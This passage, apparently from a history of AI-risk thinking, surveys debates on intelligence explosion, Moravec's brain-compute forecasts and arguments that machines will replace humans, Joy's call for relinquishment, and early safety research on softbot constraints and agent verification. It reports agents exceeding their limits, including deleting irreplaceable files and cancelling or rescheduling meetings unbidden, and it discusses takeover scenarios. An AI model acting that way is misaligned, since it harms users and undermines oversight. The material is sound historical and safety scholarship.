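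The conclusion depends on the fourth step. Someone can accept that progress will be gradual and that people will fill their bodies with electronics, and still expect the robots to pull ahead. Gradual change gives people valuable time to notice problems, but it does not determine who ends up in charge. The evidence for the fourth step was poor. The implants Brooks described restored hearing, sight and walking, but none improved planning or invention, where people would have to stay ahead. A robot can also get a new processor without surgery. Brooks expected some cultures to accept these technologies much later than others, so even if his "we" kept up, it would exclude many people.

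The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, another contributor to the *Spectrum* report, gave a reason to doubt that implants could keep pace at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) noted that devices for sending signals from the brain to a computer had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006, and that enthusiasts extrapolated this to the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored the intense concentration that every bit required. Removing that limit would require learning far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The argument from complexity therefore counts against Brooks's merger too. If the brain is too complicated to copy, it is probably too complicated to upgrade at will, but engineers might still build an intelligent machine on some other plan.

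In a more promising version of the merger, which Vinge attributed to the novelist David Brin, the computer supplies processing power, like an extra layer of cortex, and the human supplies desires and goals. People would not need to out-think machines, only to keep deciding what the thinking is for. Vinge liked this route, which he called intelligence amplification, because it might let researchers keep up with events and give them some thoughtful control. But he did not think it was reliably safe. If extreme amplification came abruptly, it would put great power in the hands of a naturally "bloody-minded" species. He also said that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this contest over the longer run.

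Vinge (2005) had discussed the danger more fully five years earlier, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He passed on a friend's argument that evolved creatures inherit violent tendencies from millions of years of evolution, so a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive than an enhanced person. Vinge thought this a valid worry. He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

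The same talk distinguished two speeds of transition, a distinction Brooks's slogan leaves out. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may never agree on when it began. In a "hard takeoff" it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, so he and Brooks agreed that a gradual transition would be good news but disagreed about whether to count on one. In a passage of his 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagined a group working deliberately through the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours.

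The Boeing comparison does not count against that scenario, because Vinge's group is trying to build the machine, and years of patient work can still produce a sudden result. But Vinge's own evidence for sudden results was not strong. He cited the Slammer worm, hostile software that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003, and the rise of early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals. Slammer copied itself very quickly but did not become more intelligent, and the rise of humans took far longer than a few hours.

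In 2017 Brooks defended gradualness without relying on the merger of people and machines. He wrote that merely annoying machines would come first, then really grumpy ones, then more belligerent ones, all long before anyone built a machine that wanted to destroy people. By then people would have plenty of experience and would have changed both the machines and the world around them, so I. J. Good's machine would not arrive in a world otherwise like that of 1965. This argument is better than the one from implants, but it assumes that early machines will fail in the same ways as later ones, and visibly enough for people to learn from the failures.

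### Whether growth in intelligence levels off

Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm and was now trying to build software modelled on the human neocortex, told *Spectrum* that an exponential increase in intelligence would "never happen". He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but denied that runaway growth in intelligence would follow.

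Hawkins objected partly to the word "singularity", which in physics means a place where some quantity becomes infinite. He saw no reason to expect that of technology, but neither did the people he was arguing with. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, had explained that he meant something like the edge of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and Vinge had said in 2005 that nothing need become infinite.

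Hawkins's other two reasons are more serious. First, he said that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a better design or a bigger brain is not enough. The need for experience would slow each generation of machines, at least where learning means waiting for something to happen in the physical world. But a program can pass what it has learned to its copies, so later machines need not learn everything again. Second, he said that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially, and that matter, energy and time always run short. Resources would certainly limit growth eventually, but that limit may lie far above human intelligence.

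Trends can also stop well before reaching a physical limit. Brooks observed that the storage of a 400-dollar iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. If the trend had continued, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the most expensive iPhone that year had 256 because customers did not want much more storage than their music needed. Nordmann argued that Moore's law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, which gave no reason to expect similar trends in biology or cognitive science. These examples weaken forecasts that extrapolate a trend more than they weaken Good's argument, which relied instead on machines designing machines.

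In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware is no use without software to match, and that such software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They thought a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* presents the argument as a choice between understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

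In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer critics who said that software was not advancing or that the brain was too complicated. The complaint may be fair, but it does not show that the book's answers were correct. AI Impacts made the more useful criticism that Allen had given no measure of the rate of progress in brain science or AI. Without one, nobody can say whether progress will be too slow to meet a predicted date.

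The complexity brake is a reason to think human-level AI is distant, because it slows human scientists, who can each master only so much and have to divide a subject among themselves. Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might eventually occur, and their argument leaves open whether the brake would also slow a machine that could master all the specialisms at once.

Chalmers stated most exactly what an intelligence explosion requires. A machine slightly more intelligent than its designers must always be able to produce another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same proportion. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns could prevent this, but he thought they were unlikely to set in near the human level. He argued that the difference in design ability between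 Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing important.

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a set of replies to Chalmers, including one by Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who in 1984 had described the worst case for an AI winter. McDermott attacked Chalmers's assumption that the method that produces the first human-level machine will be "extendible", meaning that people or machines can keep improving it to produce more intelligent machines. A method that has worked up to some point may yield no further improvement. In a companion note he argued that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

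A planning problem where each additional item doubles the work shows the connection most clearly. Each doubling of a computer's speed lets it handle only one more item in the same time. Vinge had already said in 2005 that the singularity may never come if the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, and that the symptoms would be failed software projects and falling demand for faster chips. McDermott's point is a good one about exact solutions to the hardest problems. But people do not find exact solutions to those either, so a machine with better approximations could still far outperform them.

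The writer Ramez Naam, whom the essayist Gwern quotes, later quantified a version of the levelling-off argument. He reckoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This seems too pessimistic even on his own assumption. If the team has an intelligence of 1, it solved a problem of difficulty 4 by building a machine of intelligence 2. If that machine, being twice as able, can solve a problem of difficulty 8, its successor has an intelligence of about 2.83, a 41% improvement. The next two steps bring improvements of 19% and 9%, and growth levels off, as Hawkins expected, but at four times the team's intelligence.

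### Far off and safe

Hofstadter gave one of the longest timescales in the *Spectrum* report and one of the bleakest accounts of what would follow. He said the consequences would be enormous because humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet. In an interview quoted that month in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass it "would spell the end of human life", but he was comfortable because he did not expect to see it.

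Other writers also treated timing and safety as separate questions, and their answers covered most of the possible combinations. Kurzweil thought the singularity was near and would be welcome. Chalmers allowed that human-level AI might take centuries, but still devoted part of his paper to how people should handle what came after. Vinge gave the same dates for a soft takeoff and a hard one, and changed only his estimate of people's chances.

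Brooks also separated the question of when intelligent machines would arrive from the question of whether people could control them. He strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not come before 2030, the year by which Vinge expected them, and he said that matching a few basic abilities of young children might take ten years or a hundred. He based his reassurance about control on people staying a step ahead of the machines, not on how long the machines would take to arrive. Moore and Pinker, by contrast, gave reasons only for doubting that a singularity was coming, and did not argue that people could control intelligent machines if they did arrive.

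## The view that machines would surpass and replace people

Brooks expected people to stay a step ahead of their machines, but Hans Moravec, who founded the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to surpass people permanently and looked forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a "postbiological" future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have replaced it. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, held a similar view.

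### Why succession seemed acceptable

Moravec argued that other animals pass on almost everything through their genes, but people also pass on culture, the knowledge they keep in libraries, computers and one another's heads, and that machines do more of this work every year. He thought that once machines could build, repair and improve themselves, culture could continue without human bodies, which he called a genetic takeover. He did not count this as a loss, because he valued the culture and thought biology preserved it badly, since much of what a person learns dies with them even though their genes usually survive in relatives. A decade later, in *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" that would learn human skills and share human goals and values.

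Minsky was more concerned with the limits of the brain. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he cited experiments in which people learned and retained no more than about two bits of information a second. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would end with about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to get past such limits by attaching artificial parts to their brains, and eventually by replacing the brains altogether. He answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children", and saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", since people would be turning themselves into machines.

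Both arguments rely heavily on the comparison with children, and neither man did much to support it. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because the children resemble them and mostly wish them well. Whether machines would do either depends on how people build them. Minsky asked what mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes, but left both questions open. He knew that a machine's goals could go wrong, since he also imagined one that takes over the earth's resources to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics.

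Moravec described the transition more as competition than as parenthood. He wrote in *Robot* that after a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space. He thought governments could tax the robots to keep people in high style, perhaps for a long time. The marsupial example fits badly with the idea that robots would inherit from people, because the marsupials left nothing to the animals that replaced them.

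It is also unclear who had agreed to this. Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him. He said his scientist friends, by contrast, could easily think of enough problems to fill several centuries.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec put a date on his prediction because he thought he could calculate how much computing a brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he measured this in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robotics researchers had written programs that did a similar job.

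1. The retina reports edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

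Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997, which left them a million times too slow. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings. Computers would reach the required speed around 2017 if they doubled in speed every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, or around 2027 if they doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s. Moravec said they would reach it before 2030.

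He used Deep Blue to check his figure for the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

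This calculation compares what a piece of tissue accomplishes with what a program accomplishes, unlike the one Horgan criticised. But Moravec could make the comparison only for the retina. In a commentary published with the paper, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is highly optimised and flat, and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Sandberg instead counted spikes between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina might be either more or less efficient than average tissue, so his figure could be too high or too low.

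An error of that size would move Moravec's predicted date only slightly. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, which adds seven to ten years at the doubling rates he used. His own estimate had already grown that much. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he put the brain at one trillion operations a second in 1974, ten trillion in *Mind Children* and 100 trillion in *Robot*. The last two estimates still gave about the same date, because computers had become cheaper faster than he expected. A much larger error would delay the date more, and Grace (2015) cited a later estimate by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

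### What Moravec assumed about software

A fast computer still needs a program. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that very efficient programs could do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time, and that researchers would find such programs once they had the machines to run them.

Moravec drew his evidence from the history of his own field. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories spent less on each machine as prices fell. Then power began to double every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars soon followed. John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at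 two Newtons and three Einsteins. Many other long-time researchers scoffed at Moravec's dates and found a few centuries more believable.

The economist Robin Hanson made the best objection at the time in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers worked on problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help with those.

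Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious and that robots would have to acquire it from the bottom up, much as animals had. He thought engineers could do this by trial and error, since evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments. In a small model, he supposed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20. The same budget spent on ten researchers with supercomputers would give them enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This concession makes the date when hardware became powerful enough the earliest likely date for human-level machines. Moravec allowed extra time beyond that date when he predicted robots with human intellectual capabilities by 2040.

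He also foresaw that engineers would produce the programs using big computers at a factory, each perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot. These computers would learn from large sets of examples under human supervision, and the makers would copy the results into every robot they sold.

### Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, accepted the hardware forecast and was horrified by its implications. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) expected machines a million times as powerful as current personal computers by 2030, which would be enough to build what Moravec and Kurzweil envisioned. He did not believe that the robots would be humanity's children. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he thought engineers overestimated their ability to design things.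 Now he thought he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species".

Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as robotics. Unlike a bomb, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply, and making one would take knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. He also took seriously the possibility of losing control gradually, which he found in a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski thought people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the argument, although he considered Kaczynski criminally insane and one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's.

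Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and an ethical code under which scientists reported violations.

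The precedents are real, but they apply much better to germs than to AI. Joy himself wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. A laboratory improving speech recognition might use the same computers and methods as one trying to build a robot that surpasses people, and Joy did not say where such research should stop. Even so, colleagues sometimes made his proposal sound more sweeping than it was. *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, an article by a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, described him as calling for a complete end to robotics research.

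### The Stanford symposium and other replies

On 1 April 2000, Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Moravec, Kurzweil and five others to Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter admitted choosing speakers sympathetic to the idea that machines could be conscious, because he did not want another debate on that question. The panel was therefore not a representative sample of AI researchers.

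Moravec told Joy that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". In his talk, transcribed by organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he argued that a company with a slightly better process grows at its rivals' expense, so the incentive to continue is tremendous. He also expected society to develop something like an immune system. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, a thousand times as many people would work on a defence as had worked on the disease.

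The point about incentives is strong, and Vinge had made much the same one in 1993, but it shows only that relinquishment is difficult. Believing that nobody can prevent succession is no reason to welcome it. The immune system is a poor answer to the danger from robots because it works only if the defenders are at least as capable as the attackers, and Moravec predicted machines that would outdo people at everything.

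Craig Kaplan's unofficial notes, published in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), record other speakers' replies. Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology, said that abandoning research would leave people ignorant of the real dangers and leave the technology to "bad guys". John Holland, a computer scientist known for genetic algorithms, doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. He recommended regulatory bodies like those that followed the Manhattan Project, and said the most important thing was to avoid irreversible mistakes. His advice was practical because people could follow it without settling whether Joy or Moravec was right. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained research was probably naive. That October, his *Promise and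 Peril* (2000) argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment.

At a Carnegie Mellon conference the same month, Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, rejected the forecast that Joy and Moravec shared. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), Reddy did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. His objection was sensible in 2000, when the laboratories had little money and commercial robots had few buyers, but it has not lasted. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions written partly by AI models, refers to a "multi-billion dollar GPU boom", meaning spending on the graphics processors that run AI.

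### The hardware when the abilities arrived

Moravec's forecast of computer prices was very good. Grace found that hardware prices in 2015 were in line with it. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card for video games, the GeForce RTX 5090, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The card only works inside a computer, which adds to the price, and its many parallel operations are not quite the instructions Moravec was counting, but these differences are small for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

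Machines' abilities developed less regularly. The two graphics cards that trained the Toronto image-recognition network in 2012 could do about 3 trillion operations a second between them, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and about the same as Deep Blue. Selman later took the success of deep learning as support for Moravec's view that ability depends on hardware.

Language needed far more computing, but mostly in training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was among the first programs to write fluent prose on almost any subject. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 trillion operations a second, would need about a hundred years to do that, and his factory computer, a thousand times faster, would need about five weeks. Once trained, GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to produce each word or piece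 of a word, so the slower machine could write nearly 300 of them a second. Moravec's figure was for running a mind, and GPT-3 takes much less computing than that to run.

McCarthy's view has held up less well. Some undiscovered program might be able to hold a conversation on a 1970s computer, but the programs that learned to do it needed machines millions of times faster. Hanson's objection was partly right, because knowledge was a bottleneck. Programs got past it by learning from enormous collections of human writing, which also required the computing power to process them.

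Robots are the clearest case against a simple link between hardware and ability. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected general-purpose robots with reptile-like abilities between 2000 and 2010, running on 1,000 MIPS, and expected robots that could reason to come last, in the 2030s. By *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he had raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS but still hoped for a machine by 2010 that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Desktop computers already exceeded 10,000 MIPS in 2008, but no such robot existed by the end of 2010. Programs could write essays and computer code before robots could reliably tidy a house.

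In the same article, Moravec said his assumption would be wrong if some animal or human skill still eluded robots after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Scientists would then have to look for whatever brains have that computers lack. By his measure, robots can now have that much power, yet they still have trouble with ordinary housework. The missing ingredient may simply be experience. People have written down much of what they think but have recorded far less about physical sensations, such as how a cup feels when it starts to slip.

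## The view that software agents needed built-in limits

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington worried about programs they were already building, rather than the machines Moravec and Joy expected decades later. Their "softbots" were software agents that took a person's request, worked out which Unix commands would achieve it, and issued them. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, a paper for that year's AAAI conference, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined telling a softbot to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape. In their other example, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

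Both machines do what they were told, and neither needs to be clever or hostile to cause the damage. Weld and Etzioni took from Asimov the principle that an agent should put avoiding harm to people above obeying them, and asked four questions about it:

1. How should researchers define "harm" formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computing?
3. What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with the need to avoid harm?
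4. When should an agent stop a person from harming herself?

They offered technical answers to the first three and a sketch for the fourth. They also predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. The "call to arms" asked colleagues to find such a way before releasing agents into the real world. This argument for acting early did not depend on any forecast about human-level AI, because any agent able to delete files could delete the wrong ones.

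### Two kinds of constraint

In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, people list particular conditions that the agent must protect, and the agent's planning program checks its plans against the list. The scheme includes no general definition of harm. It has two kinds of constraint, one strict and one lenient.

The strict one, called dont-disturb, forbids every step of a plan from making a protected condition false if it was true at the start. Suppose a plan has n actions. Let W₀ be a description of the world before the first action, and Wⱼ a description of the world after action number j. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

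if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees that the statement on the right is true. The substitution θ replaces the variables in the condition C with particular objects, so a rule about any file f becomes a rule about one named file.

The word "if" means that a dont-disturb constraint protects a condition only where it already holds. Suppose the condition is that nobody else can read a user's files, but one of them is already open to everyone. The agent must not expose any of the others, but it has no duty to close that one. One advantage is that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. If the constraints instead required the agent to make conditions true, no general procedure could always determine whether they were consistent.

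The lenient constraint, restore, covers things like hanging up the phone and closing drawers. It asks only that the condition hold again at the end, and it gives way to the user's goal, G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbol ¬ means "not". Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. The second half of the formula lifts this requirement when the goal contradicts it, for instance when the user has asked for an uncompressed file. Weld and Etzioni also wanted the agent to proceed when the only way to reach its goal leaves a file uncompressed as a side effect. The formula doesn't strictly allow this, but their planner does, because it gives up on any cleanup it can't achieve and carries on.

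They therefore answer their third question with a fixed order of priority. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. An agent has to refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files.

### The case of paper.tex

In the paper's main example, the agent works under this constraint, in which ∨ means "or":

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

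Every file must either be on tape or still exist. A user asks the agent to reduce disk use, and the planner considers adding the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file paper.tex.

Before the planner adds any action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, using a test called violation. The test returns "false" if the effect cannot break the constraint and "true" if it is certain to. Otherwise it returns the circumstances in which the effect would break it. If an effect makes P false and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the constraint fails only when Q is false as well:

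violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

Here P is "paper.tex exists" and Q is "paper.tex is on tape". Deleting the file makes P false, so the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that the deletion breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape.

The planner has four possible responses to a threat like this:

1. It can "disavow" the effect if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing. That does not work here, since paper.tex exists.
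2. It can "confront" the effect if the action produces it only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false at the time. If a bridge breaks only under a loaded truck, for instance, an agent can unload the truck before crossing. That does not work either, since rm deletes the file unconditionally.
3. It can "evade" the effect by making sure that the circumstances returned by the test will not hold after the action. The planner would then need paper.tex to be on tape, so it adds that as a new subgoal.
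4. It can "refuse" to add the action and look for another way to free space.

So the agent either leaves paper.tex alone or copies it to tape before deleting it. The second option frees disk space without losing any of the user's work.

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds goals to restore whatever the plan disturbed. To print a compressed file, for example, it plans to uncompress the file and print it, then adds a step to compress it again. Because the first pass doesn't consider cleanup, the planner can choose an action whose effects can't be undone, even when a tidier alternative is available. Weld and Etzioni admitted this, but said it hadn't happened in the cases they had investigated because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

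### What the constraints cost and assumed

The violation test is fast. If an action has e effects and the constraints contain c basic statements, the test takes time proportional to e × c, so five effects and 40 statements need about 200 comparisons. Its impact on the whole search is harder to predict, because each rejection leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one and may never stop.

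Many researchers at the time preferred to give agents a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Weld and Etzioni agreed that this could express more than their constraints could, but objected that it required too much computation. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal safely, while an agent with a utility function must find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining all of them. For similar reasons, they did not make the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless. They also considered simple reactive agents that engineers make safe by hand, but the engineers would have to redo the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

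This argument does not show that a utility function would be more dangerous. Constraints also cannot weigh one loss against another. An agent bound by the file constraint would let a hospital's computer run out of space rather than delete one worthless file that it could not back up. Weld and Etzioni listed trade-offs among their open problems. They also wanted a constraint against wasting resources, so that an agent making an omelette would break no more eggs than it needed. But finding the plan that breaks the fewest eggs may again mean examining every plan.

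The method makes three assumptions that were standard in planning research: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, nobody else changes the world while it works, and every action has fully predictable effects. Each assumption could fail in the paper.tex example. If the tape is faulty, the plan still passes the test and the agent deletes the only good copy. If a colleague edits the document between the backup and the deletion, the agent destroys the new version. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important remaining problem was to relax the assumptions of complete knowledge and a static world.

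The fourth assumption is that somebody has listed the harms in advance. A year earlier, Clarke had shown how hard it is to make general words such as "injure" precise enough for a machine. Weld and Etzioni avoided that difficulty by listing specific conditions, but an agent can still do any damage that the list leaves out. The test also misses any effect that the designers left out of their description of an action.

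Weld and Etzioni's fourth question, about protecting people from themselves, had the least satisfactory answer. They suggested naming in each constraint whom it applies to, so that an agent could enforce a rule against itself, against a user called Sam, or against everyone. But the agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, and might start tidying up while Sam is still working. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

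### Keeping a proof valid after learning

A softbot checks its plan before acting. An agent that learns from experience changes its plan later, so the earlier check may no longer apply. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory quoted the call to arms and answered it with agents that recheck their plans after each change. Like Weld and Etzioni, she replaced Asimov's first law with specific properties, such as "Never delete a user's file."

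Gordon's most striking example of a dangerous adjustment came from 1991, when AT&T connected its own generators to New York's power grid to help with a shortage. The resulting overload cut off the company's own power. Its regional network failed, then communications failed across the country, and air travel stopped. People had made that adjustment by hand, but Gordon expected software to make more and more such adjustments.

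She represented an agent's plan as a diagram of finitely many states joined by arrows, each labelled with the actions that lead from one state to the next. A program can then verify the plan through model checking, in which it searches every state the plan can reach and either confirms that a property holds or produces a counterexample.

Her running example is a planetary lander with two rovers. One rover collects samples and passes them to the second, which carries them to the lander. The designers want two properties:

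- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
- Whenever the first rover makes a delivery, the lander eventually receives something.

The three plans are tiny, but Gordon thought most readers could not tell by looking whether the combination had these properties. Model checking showed that it did.

If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can remove transmitting from its plan. Gordon proved that this change needs no new check, whatever the plan's size. Removing an action, or narrowing the conditions for a move, can only reduce the set of action sequences the plan allows. If every sequence had the property before, every remaining one still has it. Adding an action or widening a condition may not preserve the property, because it can introduce new sequences.

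Some changes preserve only certain properties. For example, an agent might move a condition from one arrow to another that leads back to the same state. For a single plan, this preserves any guarantee that something never happens, but it can break a guarantee that something eventually happens, because the agent may now repeat the loop forever.

The proof about removing actions does not guarantee that a usable plan is left, because a plan that allows no behaviour at all satisfies every property. The learning program also has to check for this. Gordon noted the problem but did not deal with it in the paper.

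For changes without a guarantee, she looked for faster ways to repeat the check. In her largest experiment, three agents, each with 45 states, shared 12 joint actions, so their combined table had about 1.1 million entries. After a change that widened a condition, checking an "eventually" property from scratch took an average of 48 minutes over 30 runs. Her fastest method examined only the changed arrow and took about six millionths of a second, which was roughly half a billion times faster.

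That method never approves an unsafe change, but it rejects many safe ones. Half of its answers in this experiment were false alarms, as were a third of its answers for smaller plans of 25 states. Gordon argued that this hardly mattered, because an agent could try a long sequence of alternatives in the time the method saved. A more general method produced no false alarms in the same test, but still took 40 minutes. The gain in speed therefore came from a narrow shortcut and does not show that rechecking is easy in general.

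Gordon's approach could not handle plans that involve chance or deadlines. It could check that a lander would eventually receive its samples, but not that it would receive them by a given time. She also wrote that much work remained to determine which properties would best express Asimov's laws, so Weld and Etzioni's first question was still open.

### Uncertainty and asking a person

In 2001 David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California published a direct response to the call to arms that dropped its assumption of predictable effects. They had practical reasons, because their institute was using a system of software agents. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the system as helping an organisation with everyday coordination by monitoring activities, gathering information and keeping people informed. Each person's agent could also reschedule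 that person's meetings.

The first version of the agents learned rules from their users' past choices and sometimes applied them badly. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, reported that one agent cancelled a meeting with the head of Tambe's division. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want, and a third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. These harms were minor, but they would be easy to leave off a list of harms to prevent.

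The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The designers list the possible states, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a numerical reward for the results. An algorithm calculates which action has the highest expected reward in every state. One action is to ask the user. People often decide better than the agent, but they may be slow to answer while colleagues wait in the meeting room. The agent hands over a decision when the expected benefit of the person's judgement outweighs the harm from the delay. In the version by Scerri and colleagues, the agent can ask, postpone the meeting if nobody answers, ask again, and finally decide for itself.

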